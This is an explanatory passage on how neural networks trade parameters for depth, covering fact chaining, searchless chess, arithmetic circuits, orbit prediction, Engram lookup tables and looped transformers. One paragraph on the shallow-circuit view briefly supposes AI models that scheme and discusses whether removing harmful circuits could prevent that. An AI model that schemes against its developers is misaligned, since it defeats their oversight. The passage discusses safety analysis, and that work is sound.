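Experiments provide better evidence about networks of practical size. In these experiments, the network usually learns the facts in training and stores them in its parameters, rather than reading them from the prompt. The experiments therefore test how it combines stored facts in one forward pass, without writing out the intermediate steps.

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue et al., 2024) trained small transformers on invented facts, such as "Ana's boss is Ben" and "Ben's best friend is Carla", and on many questions that combined two facts, such as "Who is the best friend of Ana's boss?" The networks first memorized the answers. After much longer training, they also began to answer new combinations correctly, another case of grokking.

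The researchers then traced how information moved through the trained networks. The early layers retrieved the person in the middle, Ben, and the later layers used that result to retrieve Carla. A layer can retrieve only facts stored in its own parameters. By the time the network has identified Ben, the early layers have already run, so the fact about Ben's best friend has to be in the later layers. If the network also has to answer questions that start with Ben, the same fact has to be in the early layers too.

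This explains why the networks could not combine certain facts with each other, even after grokking. The networks had learned these facts, but the facts appeared in the training data only on their own and never as part of a combined question, so nothing in training favored storing a second copy of them in the later layers.

The networks did better at comparisons, such as which of two people is older. Both kinds of question use two facts, but a comparison doesn't require them in sequence. The networks could retrieve both ages together in the early layers and compare them later, so one copy of each fact was enough. They could also compare people whose ages had never appeared in a training comparison.

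A program that can repeat its own steps doesn't need extra copies, since it can go back to the same list for every fact. A fixed stack of separate layers has no way back. For example, suppose there are 1,000 people and 20 relations, such as boss or best friend, and each relation links every person to exactly one other:

| Facts in the chain | Facts stored once | One copy for each step | Every answer in a table |
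|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 60,000 | 8 million |
| 4 | 20,000 | 80,000 | 160 million |

The limit on depth therefore increases the storage a network needs, even without a table of answers. The copies still take far fewer parameters than the table, and the difference grows quickly with the length of the chain.

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, tested longer chains by training transformers from scratch on questions that combined two, three or four facts. The transformers could learn all of these, but the number of layers they needed grew in proportion to the number of facts.

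In the shortcuts for finite-state machines, the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps because the intermediate results are much smaller. A rule for rearranging five cups takes seven bits, so a network can easily combine two rules before it has computed where the ball is. To combine "boss" and "best friend" before it has identified the person the question is about, it would have to work out the answer for all 1,000 people, which takes about 10,000 bits. Identifying the first person and then following the chain one fact at a time takes much less space.

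Yao and colleagues also found that the training data needed grew exponentially with the number of facts in the chain. Training the networks on easier questions first reduced this requirement but did not remove it. A network with dozens of layers has more than enough depth to chain four facts, so a shortage of training examples will probably limit it before the number of layers does.

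## What trained networks do under both limits

A trained network has too few parameters to store an answer for every input and too few layers to simulate a long chain of events step by step. These limits suggest that it contains stored answers for common situations, short calculations that run in parallel, and fragments of a world model where training required them. Such a network should do well on new inputs that resemble its training data and worse on unusual ones, even if the same rules govern both. A pure lookup table would fail on every new input, while a complete world model with enough time to run would do equally well on common and rare inputs.

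### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer to play chess without searching during the game. They took positions from 10 million Lichess games and used Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, with 50 milliseconds of search per move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single processor 24 years. The transformer, which had 270 million parameters and 16 layers, learned to predict these estimates. To play, it scores each legal move and chooses the best.

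The network could not have stored the estimates one by one. The researchers sorted them into 128 ranges, so each estimate takes up to seven bits and the full set takes up to about 107 billion bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the network can hold less than 1% of that.

The network had not been trained on most of the positions it was tested on. In a test set of 1,000 later games, 14.7% of the positions had appeared in training, mostly from the opening. Only 1.33% of 10,000 chess puzzles began from a position in the training data, yet the network found the whole solution to 95.4% of the puzzles.

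| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | no | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, move-choosing network only | no | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations per move | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

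These are Elo ratings, which predict the results of games. A player rated 400 rating points below an opponent can expect about 9% of the score in their games, so the transformer is far weaker than the engine it learned from.

The network reached a rating of 2895 against humans in fast games on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap: humans resign lost games while programs play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more effectively.

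The network also had some help from Stockfish. In overwhelmingly good positions, several moves fell into the highest range, and the network could switch between winning plans without completing any of them. A program that searched could have avoided this by counting the moves to checkmate. When the network's top five moves all scored above 99%, the researchers checked the position with Stockfish and, if its evaluation confirmed the scores, used it to choose among those moves.

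The researchers also varied the number of layers in a smaller network while keeping the number of parameters the same. It solved 55% of the puzzles with two layers, 41% with four, 80% with eight, 81% with 16 and 80% with 32. More layers allow more successive steps, but each layer has to be narrower, and the gain stopped at about 16. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that a network with the geometry of the board built into its attention matched an ordinary design while using about 60% of the computation.

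Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a transformer can learn an approximate version of Stockfish's search algorithm. Their results rule out a complete table of positions, but a compressed policy made of many learned patterns could produce the same scores. The network's weaker play in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, is one sign of such patterns. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that the same network's rating falls from about 2750 in standard chess to nearer amateur level in Chess960. The rules are identical apart from some details of castling, so a program that worked out its moves from the rules would lose little strength.

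### Signs of look-ahead

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked inside Leela Chess Zero's network, without its usual search, to find out how it chooses moves. The network has 109 million parameters and 15 layers. It keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test which squares matter at each layer.

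The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker network did not. In each puzzle, the player moves, the opponent replies and the player moves again. The researchers made a small change to the board that altered the best move, then ran the network on both versions. They copied the network's activations for one square from the altered run into the original run.

The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. Replacing its numbers at one of the middle layers reduced the network's confidence in the right first move by an average equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the equivalent fall for the most influential other square was from 50% to 37%.

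The researchers also found an attention head that passes information from the second move's destination back to the first move's. Setting just one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention values to zero, in this head, had a large effect in more than 10% of puzzles. They then trained a simple classifier to read the second move's destination from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random parameters.

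This is strong evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them to choose its current move. But the researchers chose puzzles that seemed to require look-ahead, followed only one line of play in each, and could not identify the exact algorithm the network runs.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found faint traces of moves further ahead, up to the player's fourth. He also found that the network considers alternative lines. When he disrupted the squares involved in one line, the network often chose the other. But the mechanism varied with the position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had found mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and much less in other puzzles. The network seems to handle nearer and more distant moves in similar ways, so its look-ahead is more than a set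 of isolated tricks, but it is not a search routine that works equally well in every position.

Even when the look-ahead works, the network may not play the move it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, had the same network choose moves from its intermediate layers as if each were the last. Its rating was 993 after the sixth layer and still only 1117 after the twelfth. The last three layers raised it to 2268. (Earlier layers may contain useful information in a form that the output stage cannot read, so these ratings could understate what the network has already worked out.)

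In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer chose the right move but the final layer chose a different one. The look-ahead was still present, because a classifier could read the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. About 87% of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers had learned a general preference for safety, which is sensible in most games. They adjusted the network's internal numbers to put less weight on the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On the general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 that it had previously missed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

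The network's training targets come from search. When the researchers ran that search on the puzzles, it gave the right move 93% of its weight on average, so training did not favor this caution in these positions. The network had learned a rule that suits common positions and applied it to rare ones where a short calculation gave a better answer.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe an extreme case in a newer Leela network. White could checkmate in one move, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The researchers traced the mating move's low probability to features that overestimated a defensive problem around one of the pawns. They also found that the network evaluates candidate moves in parallel, which makes sense because it has no time to examine them one after another.

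A chess network may use more of its depth when it has to play better. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) found that a network with fixed parameters relied on deeper attention layers when playing at a higher skill level, and compared this with human players, who plan further ahead as they gain expertise.

### How language models add

A language model has plenty of room for a table of small sums. There are 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, and each answer takes at most 7.6 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the table would fit in about 21,000 parameters, and the models in these experiments have billions. Arithmetic therefore shows what training produces when a table would fit but the training text contains many other things to learn.

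In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four language models, mainly Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They gave it problems such as 226 − 68, with numbers up to 1,000, and found the parts of the network that its answers depended on. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the final position. Feedforward layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer. These parts alone reproduced 96% of the network's performance, and about 200 units (1.5%) in each layer were enough.

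Most of those units follow narrow rules. One responds when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the score of every number in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the answer leaves a particular remainder after division by some number. The researchers matched 91% of the important units to rules of this kind.

Several vague rules can together produce an exact answer. Suppose a network is computing 226 − 68. One unit supports answers from 150 to 180, another supports answers from 140 to 165, and a third supports answers ending in 8. Only 158, the correct answer, gets support from all three.

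To test whether the rules mattered, the researchers switched off all the units that followed a given rule. Accuracy on problems where the rule applied fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. It didn't fall to zero because several rules support each answer. Mistakes seemed to occur when the relevant units supported the right answer too weakly, not when there were too few units.

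Nikankin and colleagues call the result a "bag of heuristics". In Pythia, another language model, they found it at the earliest point in training when the model could do arithmetic well, and it developed gradually from there. They saw no sign of one mechanism replacing another, unlike in the small network that learned modular addition.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models, including two of the same ones, and reached a different conclusion. They found that the models represent a number as a point on a helix. One part of the representation increases steadily with the number, and the rest gives its position on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For instance, the position on the 10-number circle gives the last digit, and the position on the 2-number circle shows whether the number is odd or even.

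In the 28-layer model GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the final position. Layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that helix into an answer. This is the trigonometric method from modular addition, adapted to ordinary numbers.

The researchers tested the helix by using it to replace the network's own representation of a number. With only nine values, the helix restored 86% as much support for the right answer as the original representation did, compared with 73% for a general-purpose summary with the same number of values. However, they could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one. They found weaker evidence for the method in Llama 3.1, the most accurate of their models, and suggest that the method may be one of several working together.

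The two accounts are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, because Nikankin and colleagues describe what individual units respond to, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the representation that many of those units share. A unit that reads the circle of ten responds to every tenth number, which looks like a rule about the last digit, and one that reads the circle of 100 responds to a broad band of numbers, which looks like a rule about a range. It is still disputed whether a single procedure coordinates the units or the answer emerges from their combined outputs.

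Longer numbers are a useful test because the ordinary method of addition works for any number of digits. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) examined a small Llama model after extra training in arithmetic. The last digits of the two numbers were easy to read from the model's internal values, but the last digit of their sum was almost absent. Improving this representation did not stop accuracy from collapsing on numbers with more digits than those in training. The number of layers is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since a circuit can work out all the carries in a number of steps that grows only logarithmically with the number of digits.

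How numbers are split into tokens also affects what a model learns. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch. When each number was split into several three-digit tokens, the model had to compute each part of the sum modulo 1,000, and it developed circular representations. When each number was a single token, several methods worked, and whether circular representations appeared depended on the training algorithm. Neither parameter count nor layer count determined the outcome.

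### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts planets' movements has learned the law behind them. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

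The researchers then trained the network a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A network that already used this law to predict orbits should have been able to learn the new task from a few examples.

The network did badly, even on our own solar system. The researchers repeated the test with five other samples of solar systems and used a program to find the formula that best described the network's answers in each. They got five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, so it didn't depend on distance. When they gave a separate model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

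Johannes Kepler could predict orbits from their elliptical shape before Isaac Newton explained them with forces. A network can also predict orbits without representing forces, because the task requires only positions. Nayebi pointed out that agents can succeed without knowledge that their tasks never test. A description of ellipses is a world model for an undisturbed planet, but it can't predict what would happen if something pushed the planet off course.

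The test measures how readily the network applies its knowledge to a new task, so it could miss knowledge that the extra training failed to use. Similar results from the board game Othello make this explanation less likely. Networks that had learned to predict legal moves were trained further to reconstruct the board. They often got some discs wrong, but the boards they produced frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks had kept what they needed to predict the next move and lost other details.

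Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on an agent walking along a line of five cells. Every network's top prediction was always a legal move, but on new tasks the networks often gave different answers for two routes that ended in the same cell. On a scale where 1 means complete consistency, the transformer, which can look back at its whole history, scored 0.48. Networks that compress their history into a state as they go scored between 0.57 and 0.78. This is consistent with the idea that a limit on carried memory encourages a network to merge histories that lead to the same situation, but these networks had no such advantage in Othello.

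The orbit result may owe more to how the researchers encoded the data than to a general weakness of transformers. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. Before training, the tokens for two neighbouring intervals are no more alike than the tokens for opposite ends of the solar system. The network had to learn which positions are close together, and it learned this only roughly. A circular orbit became a blurred cloud in its internal map, and without accurate distances the network could hardly learn a law that depends on distance.

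Liu and colleagues used the coordinates directly and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up as the network predicted further ahead. The network then learned to fit ellipses. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed representations of forces instead.

The restriction works because, under Newton's laws, a planet's current and previous positions are enough to determine its next one over a short interval. A network given a long stretch of the orbit can fit a curve to it and extend the curve, but one given only two or three points has to work out how the planet is accelerating. Here, less memory produced a better world model. The setting was much simpler than the original, with one planet orbiting a fixed sun of constant mass, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass.

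### Large tables of shallow circuits

Some people infer from findings like these that a language model is an enormous table whose entries are small circuits instead of answers. On this view, each circuit does a short calculation, many circuits share the same units, and another shallow process chooses which ones to use for a given input. This would explain why models often try one strategy after another instead of using what went wrong to build a more elaborate plan.

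GPT-3, a language model from 2020, adds up 12,288 products to compute a typical value, which takes 14 rounds if it adds them in pairs. Each of its 96 layers computes about five such sums one after another, so one forward pass takes between 6,000 and 7,000 successive steps. That is shallow compared with the million steps of a search on the large grid, but deep enough for quite complicated calculations.

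If each circuit is too simple to scheme, developers could make AI safer by finding harmful circuits during training and removing them. By one speculative estimate, a model with a trillion parameters has fewer than a quadrillion circuits, so developers might be able to check nearly all of them.

Critics reply that harmless parts can form a harmful whole, since any computer program can be built from simple logic gates, none of which is dangerous by itself. Limited storage is another problem for the estimate. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a trillion parameters hold 3.6 trillion bits. If there were close to a quadrillion circuits, that would be less than one hundredth of a bit per circuit. Most circuits would have to be combinations of shared parts, so removing one would change many others.

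A second disagreement concerns how much information passes from one forward pass to the next. A language model produces one token at a time, and each new token adds only about ten bits. Through attention, later passes can also use the internal numbers the model computed at earlier tokens, and GPT-3 has 12,288 of these per token at every layer. If later passes could use only the tokens, it would be hard to continue a complicated calculation.

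Attention has a limit too. Layer 40 can use what layer 39 computed at earlier tokens, but not what layer 80 computed. A result from a late layer can return to the first layer only as part of the written text. Attention therefore lets more information move between passes, but it doesn't allow an unlimited chain of hidden steps.

The third reply is that a world model can itself consist of many shallow circuits. The shortcuts for finite-state machines are an example, and Leela's look-ahead also fits in 15 layers. So even if each part of a network is simple, the network as a whole may still have a world model. The shallow-circuit view plausibly describes a single forward pass, but its conclusions about safety do not follow.

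### Success on rare tasks

In *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026), Cunningham uses the same metaphor to propose that a language model can do a task when it has trained on similar tasks, provided they are close enough, and fails when it has not. Models have seen far more examples than people have but generalize less well from them, so a task's rarity should predict a model's failures better than a person's.

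His example is "chmess", a version of chess with slightly different rules. A typical person might be somewhat better at chess than at chmess, but a language model should be much better. The searchless network's poor results on Chess960 fit this prediction, as do the failures on long sums and gravitational forces.

Under the theory, a model can do a rare task by dividing it into common ones. Hardly anybody has asked for the product of 132 and 832 together with the capital of Bolivia, but each half is a familiar kind of request. The theory also suggests why long tasks are harder. If each part of a task has a 2% chance of being too unusual, a model will get through ten parts 82% of the time, but 100 parts only 13% of the time.

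Cunningham's theory does not depend on how a model works inside. A network that calculates its answers could still fail on rare tasks if it had learned to calculate only in familiar cases, as Leela's network does when it misses a sacrifice. A table of shallow circuits could succeed on a rare task if the circuits happened to combine in the right way. Evidence for one theory is therefore not necessarily evidence for the other.

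The recent mathematical proofs are a hard test for both. The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes an internal OpenAI model's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been an open problem, so the model had no earlier proof to learn from. If "similar tasks" means problems with nearly the same solution, Cunningham's theory is wrong. It can still be right if the proof breaks down into familiar steps, but any proof does if the steps are small enough. Much of the difficulty is choosing the steps, and the theory doesn't explain how a model does that.

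The proofs are less of a problem for the shallow-circuit view, because a language model writes a long proof over many thousands of forward passes, and each pass could be shallow even though the reasoning as a whole is deep. But the proofs are evidence against the further suggestion that systems made of shallow circuits can only try one familiar strategy after another.

Cunningham's theory would be easier to test if researchers measured how similar a task is to the training data before seeing whether the model succeeds. Otherwise, they could too easily decide afterwards that every task the model solved was familiar and every task it failed was rare.

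## Relaxing one limit at a time

An ordinary network has a fixed number of parameters and a fixed number of layers, so it is hard to tell which limit shaped what it learned. Some newer designs loosen one limit and leave the other almost unchanged. If the argument from limits is right, adding storage alone should make a network retrieve more and improve mainly at recalling facts, while adding time alone should make it work out more of its answers and improve at tasks that take several steps, but not at recalling facts. The results only partly match these predictions.

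### A table of phrases

Adding parameters to an ordinary network also adds computation, because the network uses nearly all of them for every token. A table mostly avoids this, since looking up one row among a billion takes little longer than looking up one among a million.

In January 2026, researchers at Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced Engram, a large table that sits inside a language model. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe how it turns the last few tokens into addresses:

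1. Engram merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. It takes the last two tokens as one phrase and the last three as another. After "Alexander the Great", these are "the Great" and the full name, if each word is one token.
3. About 10^15 three-token phrases are possible, far too many to have a row each. Engram therefore applies eight hash functions to each phrase, and each function gives a row number in a separate table. Two phrases may share a row in one table, but they are unlikely to share rows in all eight.
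4. It joins the 16 retrieved rows into one long list of numbers.
5. It calculates a "gate" between 0 and 1, which determines how much of the retrieved information enters the network.

The gate is

σ(h · k / √d),

where h is what the network has computed about the current token so far, k is a transformed copy of the retrieved list, and d is the length of each. The network first scales h and k to a standard size, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the phrase means something else in this context, or if its rows mostly serve other phrases, training can make h and k point in opposite directions, so that the gate nearly closes. The network then multiplies the retrieved information by the gate, blends in a little from earlier tokens, and adds the result to h. The remaining layers continue as usual.

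Cheng and colleagues found that the gate opened at the ends of names and set phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". The rows describe phrases and do not contain answers, so the layers still have to compute the next token.

Because the addresses depend only on the text, a computer can fetch the rows from ordinary memory while the first layers are running. A table of 100 billion parameters slowed an 8-billion-parameter network by only 2.8%.

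The researchers compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts network, a common design with many alternative feedforward blocks ("experts"), only a few of which run for each token. The baseline had 72 of these experts. For the Engram version, the researchers removed 17 of them and used the freed parameters for a table of 5.7 billion parameters. Both networks had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion of them for each token and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. A third network had a table of 18.5 billion parameters and did no more computation per token.

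| Test | Experts only | Engram, same total size | Engram, larger table |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| MMLU-Redux (a corrected version) | 60.6 | 64.0 | 64.5 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

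Cheng and colleagues highlight gains of 3.4 points on MMLU, 5.0 on BBH and 2.4 on MATH. The MMLU figure matches the corrected version of the exam; the gain on the original was 3.0. Oddly, the table added five points on BBH, which tests reasoning, and almost nothing on PopQA.

However, the comparison at equal size keeps the storage limit fixed and moves parameters from a form that needs computation to one that needs very little. Only the third network has more storage, and its extra gains lean slightly more towards facts: 1.8 points on PopQA, 1.1 on TriviaQA, 1.6 on BBH and none on MATH. Cheng and colleagues suspect that this network needed more training.

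They also looked for the best way to divide capacity between table and calculation. In smaller networks, they kept the total parameters and the computation per token fixed, and varied how the parameters left idle by a typical token were split between experts and the table. The prediction error followed a U-shaped curve. For networks of 9.9 billion parameters, it fell from 1.725 with experts alone to 1.711 when the table had about a fifth of the idle parameters. With about 60% in the table, the network did only as well as with no table. Networks of 5.7 billion parameters did best at nearly the same split.

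The improvement at the bottom of the curve is small, equivalent to raising the probability of the right token by about 1.4%. But the curve has the shape one would expect if predicting text is partly retrieval.

### Why a table might help with reasoning

Cheng and colleagues argue that an ordinary network wastes its first layers on rebuilding familiar phrases. They cite an earlier analysis of how a language model processes the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first two layers, the model represents Wales as a country. It represents the title by the fourth layer and Diana herself only by the sixth. A table could supply "Princess of Wales" in one step and leave more layers for everything else, so adding storage would have a similar effect to adding computation time.

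Their evidence comes from several directions. When they read out predictions from intermediate layers, the Engram networks approached their final predictions sooner, and the difference was greatest in the early layers. The fifth layer of the Engram network also resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the baseline. In a separate 12-layer network, a single table worked best at the second layer and became less useful the later it came. (At the first layer, the gate had too little context to judge what was relevant.)

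This evidence fits the explanation, but most of it is indirect. The researchers compared layers using the last tokens of names, where a table of phrases should help most. Also, even if two layers hold similar information, the network may not be equally able to continue a long calculation from each.

A more direct test is variable tracking, in which a network follows a chain of assignments scattered through a long text. The baseline scored 77.0%, and an Engram network with the same prediction error scored 87.2%. But the table may have helped by leaving attention free to search distant parts of the text, which is another benefit that Cheng and colleagues propose. Adding links to the chain and checking whether Engram's advantage grew would better separate the two explanations.

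They also switched off the table after training. The network kept only 29–44% of its performance on factual tests, but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. So the network depended on the table for facts, even though having a table had barely raised its PopQA score. The baseline presumably stored many of the same facts in its experts.

### Fitting the table into less space

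DeepSeek later used Engram in a released model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) places its tables in the second and fifteenth blocks of layers, as in the original experiment. They have 768 million rows and take up 203 gigabytes, but each token uses only 48 of the rows.

*N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (Han, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to 51 gigabytes. The method replaces each of the 256 numbers in a row with a two-bit symbol and stores one 16-bit scale per row, which comes to just over two bits per number. One small decoder for the whole table turns the symbols back into approximate numbers. A symbol's value depends on the symbols before it, so a row can contain many more than four different values. Each row is stored separately, and the computer reconstructs only the rows it needs.

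This is the usual trade of time for storage, but the losses in speed and accuracy are small. Fetching and rebuilding every row for a text of 4,096 tokens took 0.19 milliseconds from a graphics processor's own memory and 6.5 milliseconds from ordinary memory. The PopQA score fell from 44.2 to 43.7, and the average over 40 tasks did not fall. When memory was short, the smaller table cut the time to read eight such texts on four processors from 65 seconds to 13.

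Han and colleagues also removed the tables from three released models, by making every lookup return zeros:

| Model | PopQA (facts) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 44.2 → 20.9 | 96.4 → 95.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 36.3 → 26.6 | 87.6 → 83.0 |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | 26.6 → 11.8 | 90.8 → 13.0 |

The DeepSeek result looks as if the table stores facts and the layers do the reasoning. It also counts slightly against the idea that the table's main benefit is depth, since removing the table barely affected the mathematics. But the model can write out its working on these problems, which gives it extra time even without the table. LongCat, by contrast, collapsed on almost everything, including programming and exam questions. Removing part of a trained network shows what the rest depends on that part for, which may be much more than the facts it contains.

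Two other experiments suggest what the rows contain. In *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026), a new model trained successfully with a frozen table from a different model, so at least some of the contents are useful outside the network that learned them. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in a small model, adding information computed from a phrase's separate tokens beat the plain table at every table size tested. Some of a phrase's meaning follows from its tokens, so a table that stores the whole meaning wastes space.

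### Writing out the steps

A language model can also gain time without gaining parameters. If it writes out intermediate steps before its answer, each new token takes another forward pass, and that pass can use everything written so far. The text carries results from the last layer back to the first, so a 96-layer network that writes 100 intermediate tokens can apply more than 9,000 layers in sequence.

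In the example with a ball under one of five cups, a network with about log T layers needed a table of 14,400 rows to combine rearrangements. A network that writes down the ball's position after every swap needs only 50 rows, one for each combination of five positions and ten possible swaps. It looks up one row per token, so 1,024 swaps take 1,024 tokens. Allowing more time makes the stored model smaller, and the network now simulates the world one swap at a time.

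Merrill and Sabharwal, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), prove how much written steps add in general. Their transformer simulates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can run any program, by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. Each token records the machine's new internal state, the symbol it just stored and the direction it moves. To read a memory cell, the transformer uses attention to find the last token that changed it.

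Without written steps, such transformers can do no more than constant-depth threshold circuits. A number of steps logarithmic in the input's length adds little, but a number proportional to the length lets them run any finite-state machine. If the number can grow as a polynomial in the length, they can solve exactly the problems in P.

The theorem applies to idealized transformers and guarantees only that suitable parameters exist. Written steps also add memory as well as time, because the text stays available to later passes. This memory matters because a Turing machine with nowhere to write would be much weaker.

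### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer can compute for longer without writing intermediate tokens. It runs a block of layers several times before producing each token, passing the full output of the last layer back to the first. If a block of 24 layers runs four times, the network applies 96 layers in sequence but stores parameters for only 24.

Looping a network's layers seems to leave its storage capacity unchanged. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) measured how many facts small networks could memorize, and found about two bits per parameter whether the layers ran once or four times.

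An experiment from late October 2026 tested the effects on both reasoning and recall. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UpLoop*, gave looped and ordinary networks the same number of parameters, the same amount of text and the same total computation in training. The ordinary network had 16 layers throughout. The looped one began with four, grew to eight and then 16 by copying layers it had already trained, and used the computation this saved to run its four middle layers twice. These are the results for the largest pair, with 1.3 billion parameters:

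| Task | Ordinary | Looped |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts (average of four tests) | 15.4 | 14.4 |
| Answering from a given text (average of five) | 22.6 | 24.6 |
| Mathematical word problems (average of six) | 5.4 | 7.6 |
| Variable assignment, mathematical form | 58.1 | 91.1 |
| Variable assignment, program form | 66.6 | 91.2 |

In the two smaller pairs, the looped network scored 0.3 and 0.5 points higher on facts, so recall hardly changed overall. This roughly matches the prediction from the argument from limits.

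However, the largest gains involve little reasoning. In the variable-assignment tasks, the prompt gives values to five variables and asks for one of them. No value depends on another, so the network only has to find the right entry in a short list. Liang and colleagues stopped the network from reading that entry during one run of the repeated layers. Blocking it in the first run made no difference, but blocking it in the second lowered the network's score by 14.5 percentage points. The network was using its extra time for retrieval, though from the prompt rather than its parameters.

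The experiment also combines looping with growth. Among the smallest networks, one that grew without looping and used the saved computation to train on more text achieved about three quarters of the same reduction in prediction error. Each network was trained only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

In *Closing the Loop*, Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) looped the 24 layers of a 1.4-billion-parameter network, running them four times without adding parameters. The looped network scored 83.3 on GSM8K, while an ordinary network of the same size trained on the same text scored 69.1. An ordinary network with 3.9 billion parameters and 72 separate layers scored 82.8. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday knowledge, looping raised the score only from 57.3 to 59.3, while the larger network reached 67.9. Extra parameters therefore helped much more than extra time on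 HellaSwag, but no more on GSM8K. However, the looped network used about four times as much computation in training as the ordinary network of the same size, and the researchers did not check how well the ordinary one would do with four times as much text.

### Using one copy of a fact

Looping should help most with questions that require chaining facts, such as "Who is the best friend of Ana's boss?", because a looped network can reuse its first copy of the facts instead of storing a second one in later layers.

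*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) examined looped networks that had learned to follow such chains. The prompt gave the starting point and the relations, but none of the intermediate answers. As the network looped, those answers could be read from its internal numbers in the order of the chain. When the researchers replaced the part of those numbers that represented one intermediate answer, the later steps and the final answer changed accordingly. When they substituted the same intermediate answer from a chain that had reached it by a different relation, the final answer stayed the same more than 99.5% of the time.

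That is good evidence of a world model in the sense used here. The network stores how things are related and computes the consequences by applying the same facts repeatedly.

Extra time does not guarantee this, though. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) asked two-step questions whose middle person had never appeared in a two-step question during training. An ordinary transformer answered almost none of them, and neither did a standard looped one, probably because its first loop produces an answer in a form that the second can't use as a question. Zhang and Chen then built networks that convert the middle person back into the form of an input token before the second loop. Two of the three versions answered nearly all the questions when training rewarded only the final answer. When they were trained to predict every token, as language models are, their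 accuracy rose and then declined.

Ordinary training on large amounts of text also develops this skill slowly. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026), models had to follow one link in a text and then recall a birth year. They showed the first signs of success only with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens.

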